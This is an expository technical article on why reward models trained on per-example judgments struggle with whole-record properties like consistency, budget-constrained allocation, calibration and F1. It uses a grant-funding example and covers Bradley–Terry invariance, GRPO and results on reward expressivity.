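# Training Reward Models on Per-Example Judgments When the Target Property Is Non-Decomposable

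## Reward models and per-example judgments

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's output a numerical score. Developers use reward models to train language models towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People or other AI systems judge many example outputs, and the reward model learns to predict their judgments. Nearly all of these judgments concern a single output or two outputs that answer the same request, but some of what people want from an AI system depends on how it behaves across many requests.

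Suppose a foundation has money for 100 grants and receives 1,000 applications. A language model reads each application and writes a decision, fund or decline, with a short justification and an estimate of the chance that the project will meet its aims. A reader may well find any one decision defensible, but the decisions can still be bad as a set. The model may have funded one of two nearly identical applications and declined the other, one region may have received most of the money though its applicants were no stronger, and projects given a 90% chance of success may succeed 60% of the time.

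### How a reward model trains a language model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A prompt is the language model's input text, here an application with the foundation's instructions, and a response is its output text. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

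OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for training reward models on human judgments. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. The reward model learned from pairs of responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Its training data covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so their judgments were noisy. The reinforcement-learning stage then ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the responses in place of the contractors.

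Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of a person, which saves money but doesn't change the form of the judgment. In a widely used judging prompt that Lambert reproduces, the AI judge receives instructions, one user question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Developers have also added other training stages alongside RLHF, notably reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks one response at a time, for example to see whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

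All of this is per-example judgment, meaning that a rater scores one response, or compares two responses to the same prompt, without seeing other cases. A case is one prompt or decision the policy has to handle, such as a single grant application.

### What comparisons leave open

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

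$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The loss for each judged pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice, and training lowers the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

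Only differences enter the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, because the constant cancels. Comparisons within prompts therefore fix the scores only up to a separate constant for each prompt. If "fund" scores 4 on one application and 2 on another, the loss does not guarantee that the first applicant is the better candidate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that, because shifting the scores doesn't change the loss, the InstructGPT team added a bias to the reward model so that the contractors' own sample answers scored zero on average. This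 single bias sets the general level of the scores but does not determine the constants for individual prompts.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much this matters in practice on a task close to the foundation's. They pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest reward-model scores. Human annotators had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of a separate batch of reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction changes only $c(x)$, so each of their six main reward models ranked the responses to any one prompt exactly as before. But between 23% and 50% of the chosen responses changed, and the average helpfulness of the chosen set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. By comparison, the original scores had beaten random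 selection by 0.37 to 0.50 points.

The constants in real reward models do carry information, even in models trained on pairwise preferences, which, unlike direct ratings, don't supervise the level of a score. The three models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, and the three trained on direct ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. Presumably a network that uses the same weights for every prompt learns something about which prompts attract good answers, but nothing in the comparison loss preserves that knowledge. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched small models with and without each prompt's average rating as an extra target. At the larger of two sizes, the model with the target selected a set rated 0.12 points higher but was slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt, at 75.3% against 76.1%. Judging within a case is a different skill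 from choosing between cases, and common benchmarks for reward models measure the first.

Other kinds of judgment can determine the constants. Judges could give each response an absolute rating, although Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative rankings and often keep ratings as metadata. Judges could also compare responses to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for. Either method would help a foundation that wanted to rank its applicants by score, but the judge still wouldn't see how the policy had treated everyone else.

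### What the policy maximises

Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains against it. The usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The outer average is over prompts. Inside it, the first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$'s responses to a prompt. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference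 model, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Developers add the penalty because a policy strongly optimized to score well tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent methods for checkable tasks drop the penalty to allow larger changes. Other work finds that a well-designed penalty improves both stability and results. With the penalty, the best policy also has an exact formula, which reweights the reference model's probabilities.

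At this stage, the free constants don't change which policy is best. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward raises $J$ by the average of $c(x)$ over prompts, which, as Matrenok and colleagues point out, is the same for every policy. For each application, only the gap between the scores for "fund" and "decline" matters, and comparisons determine that gap. But if the penalty is small, the policy will fund nearly every application on which judges preferred funding more often than not, whether there are 100 of them or 400, because the objective has no term for the number funded.

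The training algorithms follow the same pattern. A popular one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose four draft decisions on one application score 1, 2, 3 and 6. Subtracting their mean of 3 gives −2, −1, 0 and +3, and the results would be the same if every score were ten points higher. *DeepSeekMath* presents this relative scoring as a good match for reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same question. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*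 (2026), later variants differ in how they treat the standard deviation, but they all subtract the mean.

The responses in a GRPO group are alternative answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores each separately. The algorithm then compares the scores, but it does not score the group as a whole for variety or balance. In the usual set-up, as Lambert describes it, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, the unit over which a reinforcement-learning system collects its reward. The algorithm therefore does not connect one prompt with the next, and reward does not accumulate across them.

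### What a judge of one case cannot see

In the grant example, things can go wrong in three ways, each corresponding to a property the foundation wants its record to have. Cross-case consistency means treating cases the same when they are alike in the relevant respects, so two applications that differ only in the applicant's name get the same decision. Proportional allocation means distributing outcomes over many cases or samples in stated shares, as when the foundation wants each region to receive grants in proportion to its eligible applicants. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so about 70% of the projects to which the model gives a 70% chance of success should succeed.

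The judge sees one application, two draft decisions and the foundation's guidelines. That is enough to catch a draft that misreads the budget or gives a reason the guidelines forbid. But the judge doesn't know that the policy rejected a nearly identical application an hour ago, how many of the 100 grants have already gone out and where they went, or how often the same policy would reach the opposite decision if someone ran it again. The project's outcome is also still unknown, and even if it were known, a single success would be compatible with a stated chance of either 70% or 95%.

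Human judges work through many cases in a day and might remember some of them, but standard reward modelling makes little use of that memory. Lambert observes that reward modelling treats examples as independent even though people's preferences shift as they label, so the effect of remembered cases enters the data as unexplained variation.

The InstructGPT project ran into a version of this limit. Its contractors rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and gave it a series of yes-or-no flags, including one for denigrating a protected class. Earlier, they had also marked whether an output was potentially harmful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the team dropped that label because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. To measure bias, the team ran the finished model on separate benchmark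 datasets. Such a measurement can reveal a skew across many outputs, but it does not by itself change any reward. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) stress that the evaluation metrics, the reward model and the policy are numerically decoupled in RLHF, and that improving one need not improve another.

Judging single cases more carefully would not always help, because sometimes a single case gives the judge no basis for a preference. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to produce a random digit. A sensible judge has no preference between a 3 and a 5, but will prefer a set of mixed digits to a set of all 3s. Under Bradley–Terry, indifference between single digits means they all get the same score, so the expected reward is the same whether the policy always answers 3 or gives each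 digit a tenth of the time. The grant judge is in the same position when two equally strong applications come from different regions and there is money left for only one.

The score for "fund" on a given application stays the same even when the policy has already funded 500 others. This is a reason to doubt that feedback on single cases can teach a property of the whole record, but there are also reasons to hope it can. One set of weights handles every application, so a correction on one changes how the policy treats others like it. And if the judges all apply the same sound rule, a policy that learns the rule will treat like cases alike without anyone having compared them.

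An objective is decomposable if it equals the average of a fixed score given separately to each pair of case and response. The expected reward in RLHF is an example. An objective is non-decomposable if it depends on how the policy behaves over many cases or samples together and cannot be written as such an average. A property of the whole record can still be decomposable, so the grant judge's narrow view does not by itself show that the property is non-decomposable.

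## When an objective splits into separate cases

Across all 1,000 decisions, the grant foundation can measure the share of applications its model funds and how far that share is from the 10% the foundation can afford. The share is an average in which each "fund" counts as one and each "decline" as zero, so a judge can score each decision without seeing any other application. The distance from 10% can't be scored this way, because the effect of one more grant depends on the other decisions. The grant brings the share closer to 10% if the model has been too strict elsewhere, and moves it further away if the model has been too generous.

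### The linearity test

Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of prompt $x$. In symbols, an objective $J$ is decomposable if there is a fixed score $s(x,y)$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, s(x,y).$$

The score can depend on the prompt and the response in any way, but not on $\pi$. $J$ is therefore a sum of the policy's probabilities, each multiplied by a constant, so it is linear in them.

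This is a simple case of a standard result in reinforcement learning. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which an agent moves through a series of states and picks an action in each. The occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and expected reward is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$ over all states and actions. For a language model that answers separate prompts, the prompt $x$ is the state, the response $y$ is the action, and $d_\pi(x,y)$ is $p(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$.

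Linearity gives a test for any proposed objective. Take two policies and mix them, so that on each prompt the model follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. If $J$ is decomposable, then

$$J\big(\lambda \pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2\big) = \lambda J(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) J(\pi_2).$$

The converse also holds when there are finitely many prompts and responses. If an objective passes the test for every pair of policies and every $\lambda$, it is a linear function of the probabilities plus a constant, and its coefficients give the scores.

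Suppose one policy funds every application and another funds none. Using the first on 10% of applications and the second on the rest gives a funded share of 10%. This is the weighted average of 100% and 0%, so the funded share passes the weighted-average test. The squared distance from a 10% target fails it. That distance is 0.81 for the policy that funds everything and 0.01 for the one that funds nothing, which gives a weighted average of 0.09. But the mixture hits the target, so its squared distance is zero, and no fixed score for single decisions can reproduce that result.

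### Limits of a fixed score

By the formula, a policy's score on each prompt is an average of the scores of its possible responses, so it cannot exceed the highest of those scores. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, namely one that gives a top-scoring response to every prompt. If two policies both reach the maximum $M$, any mixture of them scores $\lambda M + (1-\lambda)M = M$ and is also optimal.

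Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies can be made optimal by a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current step. Each such reward determines which actions are permitted in each state, and a policy is optimal if and only if it takes only permitted actions. Uniformly random play therefore can't be the only optimal policy in rock-paper-scissors, because if it is optimal, always choosing rock is too. Such a reward also can't express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is mixing the two.

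In Lemma 1, Zahavy and colleagues make the same point about objectives that are curved functions of the occupancy measure. They state that for some MDP and some convex function, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the function. Their example is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In the random-digit task, entropy is $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$. A model that always answers 3 has zero entropy, as does one that always answers 5. An even mixture of the two has an entropy of 0.69, and a uniform choice among all ten digits has the maximum, 2.30. Every deterministic policy therefore has the lowest possible entropy, but under any fixed reward some deterministic policy is optimal.

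If every digit gets the same score, all policies have the same expected reward, so any randomness in a trained model must come from another source, such as the KL penalty, which is nonlinear.

### How objectives depart from linearity

The table below lists objectives that fail the test, ordered roughly from mild failures to severe ones. $A$ and $B$ stand for decomposable objectives.

| Kind of objective | Form | Grant example |
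|---|---|---|
| Sum over pairs | average of a fixed score for two cases | how often near-identical applications get the same decision |
| Ratio of averages | $A(\pi)/B(\pi)$ | share of funded projects that succeed |
| Constraint on an average | maximise $A(\pi)$ subject to $B(\pi) \le c$ | highest total quality with at most 10% funded |
| Curved function of the distribution | $F(d_\pi)$ | squared distance between regional shares and their targets |
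| Worst case | $\min_i A_i(\pi)$ | success rate of applicants in the worst-served region |

In a sum over pairs, each pair still has a fixed score, which a judge who saw both cases could supply. The number of pairs makes this difficult, since 1,000 applications form 499,500 pairs. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that the computation needed for a single training update on a non-decomposable loss generally grows with the square of the number of examples. Researchers therefore often replace such a loss with a decomposable one or bound it by one.

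An objective that involves a ratio or a constraint can often be split into separate cases by attaching a penalty to each error or decision. *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (2015) studies measures computed from a confusion matrix, the table of how often a classifier assigns each label to each true class. If the measure is linear in the entries of that table, maximising it amounts to cost-sensitive classification, in which each kind of error has a fixed penalty. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes how some harder measures reduce to a series of such problems. The learner trains with one set of penalties, checks the result against the overall goal, adjusts the penalties and trains again. A foundation could enforce its budget this way by subtracting a penalty from the policy's reward for every grant and raising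 the penalty until the policy funds only 10% of applications.

A fixed charge per grant can still fail to identify the right policy. Suppose 200 applications are equally good and there is money for 100. If the charge is below the value of a grant, the best policy is to fund all 200, and if it is above, the best policy is to fund none. If the two are equal, every policy ties, including the one that funds exactly 100.

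This problem is more severe for worst-case objectives. Suppose two regions have equally strong applicants for the last grant, and the objective is the worse-off region's chance of getting it. A policy that always picks the same region scores zero, whichever region it picks, while a coin toss scores one half. A linear objective that gave both fixed policies zero would have to give the coin toss zero as well, because its score for the coin toss is the average of their scores.

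Skalse and Abate prove a general result about such combinations. Suppose a developer has $k$ rewards, perhaps one for each region, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected values $J_1, \dots, J_k$. If any single reward gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the $k$ rewards does too. Each $J_i$ is linear in the occupancy measure, and so is the expected value $J$ of the single reward. Two policies with the same $J_1, \dots, J_k$ tie under the rule, so they also have the same $J$. Since $J$ is linear and depends only on $J_1, \dots, J_k$, it is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

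Skalse and Abate then consider four rules that developers might want. One ranks policies by their worst reward, one counts how many rewards reach a threshold, and one maximises a reward subject to a minimum on another. The last ranks the rewards in strict order of priority, using the second only to break ties in the first. None of these rules can be expressed as a single reward except in degenerate cases, such as when the same reward is always the lowest under the first rule.

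A developer could respond by choosing a richer way to state the objective. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives, from ordinary rewards to formulas of temporal logic. They proved, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first could express every ranking of policies that the second could. They argue that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. For example, a function of several expected rewards can express anything that depends on the occupancy measure, but in general this requires one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or two million reward functions for 1,000 states and two actions.

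Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, but they did not prove it, and they left the trade-off between expressive power and tractability to later work. Many nonlinear objectives are trainable. Skalse and Abate note that if a rule is a differentiable function of $J_1, \dots, J_k$, an algorithm can follow its gradient, and Zahavy and colleagues solve convex problems with ordinary reinforcement learning by letting the reward change during training. These methods give up the fixed score that, as Subramani and colleagues note, many reward-learning methods assume.

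### Three questions about a fixed reward

It is easy to run together three different questions about whether a reward can capture a goal.

If the right policy is deterministic, some fixed reward always makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate's construction gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes and −1 for any other. This works even when the reasons for the policy are non-decomposable. Suppose the foundation's board has weighed all 1,000 applications together and chosen 100 that give the right regional balance. A reward for funding those 100 and declining the rest makes the board's list the unique optimum. But the board had to choose the whole list before anyone could write the reward down, and the reward doesn't help it choose among next year's applicants.

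Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard that a fixed reward must rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the best policy and the reward also has to order the imperfect policies that training produces. Suppose the foundation cares about the share of funded projects that succeed, and the best attainable share is 90%. The reward gives 0.1 points for each funded success, −0.9 for each funded failure and zero for each declined application. Among policies that fund anything, those with a 90% success rate total zero and all others total less, so the reward has the right optimum. But a policy that funds 100 projects, of which 70 succeed, totals −20, while one that funds ten, of which six succeed, totals −3 despite its lower success rate. A policy in training could therefore raise its reward by funding fewer projects without getting better at choosing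 them.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) sets out an intermediate standard, in which someone sorts the policies into good and bad, and the reward has to give every good policy a higher expected value than every bad one. For some tasks, no reward meets even this standard, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists.

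**Can judges of single cases supply the reward?** A suitable reward may exist even if no judge who sees only one case can give it. If the foundation wants to fund the 100 best applications, the right score for "fund" is positive when an application is better than the 101st best and negative when it isn't. A judge who reads one application can assess its quality but cannot tell whether it ranks 90th or 110th. If the quality of applications hardly changes from year to year, the foundation can write the cut-off into its guidelines, and judging single cases then works well, though someone still has to look at other applications to set the cut-off.

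There may also be no set of scores that fits the judgments. For any three scored responses, the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$, plus that of $y_2$ over $y_3$, plus that of $y_3$ over $y_1$, must equal zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that pooled preferences can break this rule even when the reward model has a perfect representation of the responses. For example, suppose there are three equal groups of judges, and one ranks the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$, another $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and the last $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Two thirds of the judges then prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these majorities implies a lead of 0.69 points, so the three leads add up to 2.08 instead of zero.

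Inferring a reward from what people do, instead of asking them, runs into a related problem. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by assuming that people's behaviour maximises the reward. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a ship's captain who values three ports at 10, 5 and 1 and shark-infested water at −100. The captain is under mental strain and likely to make mistakes on the dangerous route to the best port, so heads for the second best. In their model, the captain's objective includes a nonlinear penalty for departing from low-effort habits. The standard method rules out the captain's true values, because anyone who simply maximised them would sail to the best port. More data on the captain's voyages would not correct this error.

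### Making the example bigger

A good objection to this is that "one example" can include any number of decisions. If a judge scores all 1,000 decisions as a single example, regional balance, consistency and the budget all become properties of that example.

The objection has a formal basis in work on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must look like for this to be true. They start from preferences over histories, where a history is a complete record of observations and actions, and over probability distributions of histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, then there is a utility $u(h)$ for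 whole histories whose expected value ranks every distribution correctly. The reward for a new step $t$ after history $h$ is then just the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The objection is right in principle. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities of whole histories, so it passes the linearity test when the example is the foundation's complete file for the year. But the file's utility doesn't necessarily split into scores for single applications. Bowling and colleagues prove that this split requires preferences to satisfy a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. When the factor is one, grants already made don't affect how much better it is to fund the next application than to decline it. A fixed budget violates this condition once the money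 runs out.

Some objectives can't be captured even by judging whole histories. One of the four axioms, independence, requires that a preference between $A$ and $B$ stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. Suppose the foundation may fund at most 100 projects a year on average. Plan $A$ funds 100 and produces 5 units of benefit, and plan $B$ funds 200 and produces 9. The foundation prefers $A$ because $B$ breaks the limit. Now mix each plan half and half with funding nothing. Plan $B$ averages 100 projects and 4.5 units, while $A$ averages 50 projects and 2.5 units, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concludes from such reversals that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent a goal of this kind. A cap that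 must hold every year avoids this problem, because a judge can fail any year's file that breaks it.

Scores for whole histories also cannot express thresholds on probabilities. Subramani and colleagues consider the goal of making an outcome at least 50% likely, with no preference for raising the probability further. Any score that favours the outcome also favours making it more likely, all the way to certainty. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that methods based on expected utility can express only those properties of a distribution that are themselves expectations.

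Scoring batches can also change the objective slightly. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) compare a function of the policy's long-run distribution with the average of the same function over finite batches. The two agree when the function is linear but can differ when it is curved. For example, a policy that funds each application with an independent 10% chance has a long-run share of exactly 10%, so its squared distance from a 10% target is zero. But the funded share varies between batches, and the average squared distance is 0.009 in batches of ten and 0.00009 in batches of 1,000. Mutti and colleagues prove that if the batch version is the true objective, the loss from optimising the long-run version instead is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes scored together. The difference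 is therefore small for large batches, and the batch version is arguably the better goal for a foundation concerned with the grants it actually makes this year.

The practical problems with large examples are more serious. One is how much attention they demand from the judge. At five minutes an application, the judge would need 83 hours to read a single batch of 1,000, and would have to remember the early applications while reading the late ones. Bowling and colleagues note more abstractly that a reward based on the whole history generally requires remembering all of it, and that a bounded observer may be unable to compute that reward.

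Making each example larger also leaves fewer examples to train on. The 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would make only 33 batches of 1,000, too few for a reward model to learn much about what makes a batch good.

Scoring a whole batch also creates a credit assignment problem, because the learner has to work out which decisions earned the score. If each decision in a batch of 1,000 adds its own independent effect to the total, the other 999 act as noise about 32 times as large as the effect of any one decision. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified version of this problem, in which a learner sees groups of $k$ examples, along with the fraction of each group that is positive, and has to predict the labels of individual examples. When one of the candidate models is exactly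 right, the number of examples required for a given accuracy under squared error grows in proportion to $k$, and in the worst case no method can avoid this. Since each group of $k$ examples has only one label, a group label is about as informative as a label for a single example.

Grouping has no disadvantage if the candidate models differ enough in their overall rate of positives, because group totals measure that rate directly. A batch score may therefore be efficient for teaching a policy how many applications to fund, but very inefficient for teaching it which ones. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also study a favourable setting, in which the group label is a plain average of individual labels, whereas a judge's overall impression of 1,000 decisions is unlikely to be so simple.

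Much smaller enlargements are sometimes enough. Bowling and colleagues observe that adding information to the state can let rewards on single steps express some goals they otherwise could not, including goals that penalise variation in the total reward. For a fixed budget, the missing information is the number of grants left and the number of applications still to come. A judge who knows that three grants remain for 200 applications can reasonably turn down a project that would have deserved money in January, as long as the policy sees the same numbers and can learn to act on them. For consistency, counts are not enough, because the judge would need to know which similar applications had come in and what the policy had decided about them.

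## F1 and AUC, which depend on the whole test set

Suppose an expert panel has read last year's 1,000 applications in full and marked the ones worth funding, and the foundation wants to know how well its model's shortlist matches the panel's verdicts. Accuracy, the share of applications on which the two agree, is decomposable, but it is a poor guide when good applications are rare. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) gives the example of 100 cases, only five of them positive. A classifier that labels every case negative is 95% accurate but finds none of the positive ones. Researchers therefore often use F1 or AUC instead. Both are non-decomposable, but a model can still be trained for either one with feedback on single cases, given some information about the rest.

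### Why F1 is not an average

Call an application positive if the panel marked it as worth funding. The true positives (TP) are the positive applications on the model's shortlist, the false positives (FP) are the other applications on it, and the false negatives (FN) are the positive applications that the model left out. Precision is the share of the shortlist that is positive, and recall is the share of the positives that reached the shortlist:

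$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are high. In terms of counts,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

A batch with one true positive and no errors has an F1 of 1. A batch with one true positive, four false positives and four false negatives has an F1 of 0.2. The average of the two scores is 0.6, but the pooled batches have two true positives and eight errors, so their F1 is 4/12, or 0.33.

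The effect of a mistake on F1 also depends on the other decisions. One more false positive lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 in the first batch, but only from 0.20 to 0.18 in the second. A judge who sees only one wrongly shortlisted application can't know how much it lowers F1.

F1 can be split into separate cases if each case has its own F1. Suppose the model lists the errors in each applicant's budget, and the foundation computes F1 for each list and averages the results. A judge can then score each list without seeing the others. Narasimhan, Kar and Jain (2015) note in *Optimizing Non-decomposable Performance Measures* that F-measures become decomposable in settings like this, where each case has several labels.

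There are also two ways to define the goal for a single shortlist. Luo, Qiao and Zhang (2021) explain in *A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* that some researchers compute F1 from the counts expected over the whole population, while others maximise the expected F1 of a particular test set. The second is harder to compute. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues describe an early algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of cases, and a later one that reduced this to the third power. The reduction below uses expected counts.

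### From F1 to a cost for each case

Pick a target $t$ between 0 and 1 and ask whether a shortlist has an F1 of at least $t$. Multiplying out the fraction gives

$$2\,TP \ge t\,(2\,TP + FP + FN).$$

The bracket is the sum of two simpler counts. $TP+FP$ is the length of the shortlist, $S$, and $TP+FN$ is the number of positives in the pool, $P$. The condition is therefore

$$2\,TP - tS - tP \ge 0.$$

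The last term is the same for every shortlist, since the number of positives in the pool is fixed. The rest is a sum over applications, in which each positive on the shortlist adds $2-t$, each negative on it subtracts $t$, and each application left off adds nothing. If an application has a probability $\eta$ of being positive, shortlisting it adds $2\eta - t$ on average, so the best rule for this $t$ is to shortlist every application with $\eta > t/2$.

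Suppose 100 applications are strong, each with an 80% chance of being positive; 200 are middling, each with a 40% chance; and 700 are weak, each with a 10% chance. The pool then has 230 positives on average. The last column of the table gives the total reward, $2\,TP - tS$, when $t$ is 0.604.

| Shortlist | Expected true positives | F1 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong only | 80 | 0.485 | 100 |
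| Strong and middling | 160 | 0.604 | 139 |
| Everyone | 230 | 0.374 | −144 |

The best F1 is 0.604, so the cut-off is half that, 0.302, which admits the strong and middling applications. The cut-off that maximises accuracy is 0.5, which would admit only the strong ones.

The right value of $t$ is the best achievable F1. To see why, let $V(t)$ be the largest value of $2\,TP - tS - tP$ that any shortlist attains. If $V(t)$ is positive, some shortlist has an F1 above $t$, so the target is too low. If it is negative, every shortlist has an F1 below $t$. If it is zero, $t$ is the best achievable F1, and any shortlist that attains the maximum has that F1.

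The foundation needs to know the best F1 to set the rewards that lead to it, which is circular, but it can find the best F1 by searching. It can start by shortlisting only the strong applications, which gives an F1 of 0.485 and a cut-off of 0.242. That cut-off admits the middling applications too, which raises F1 to 0.604. The new cut-off of 0.302 leaves the shortlist unchanged, so the search ends. Judges who see one application at a time could supply all the labels, but someone has to count the results over the whole pool between rounds.

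Like the reward for the share of funded projects that succeed, this reward has the right optimum but misranks weaker policies. In the table, an empty shortlist gets a higher reward than one that includes everyone. Setting $t$ to the policy's current F1 avoids this, because another shortlist then has a higher $2\,TP - tS$ than the current one exactly when its F1 is higher.

### Approximate costs and moving costs

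Puthiya Parambath and colleagues prove that this reduction works for any dataset and any set of candidate classifiers, not only in the limit of unlimited data. The reduction relies on pseudo-linearity, which means that classifiers with the same F1 lie on a straight line when plotted by their rates of false negatives and false positives. If $F^*$ is the best F1 that any candidate achieves, a candidate achieves it if and only if it minimises the weighted sum of errors in which each false negative has weight $1 - F^*/2$ and each false positive has weight $F^*/2$.

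They also prove that nearly correct costs give a nearly optimal F1. The shortfall is at most proportional to the error in the costs plus the amount by which the learner's total cost exceeds the minimum. The bound includes a factor of one over the share of positives, which is about 4 when 23% of cases are positive and 100 when 1% are. Their algorithm tries evenly spaced values of $t$, trains a cost-sensitive classifier for each, and keeps the one with the highest F1 on held-out data. The values of $t$ need to be closer together when positives are rare, because the factor is larger.

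Training one classifier without cost-sensitive weights and then moving its cut-off takes less computation. This is enough if the classifier's probabilities are correct. But a simple classifier can't get every probability right, and changing the weights changes where it makes its errors, so Puthiya Parambath and colleagues conclude that moving the cut-off alone is suboptimal in general. In their experiments, moving the cut-off still helped after cost-sensitive training.

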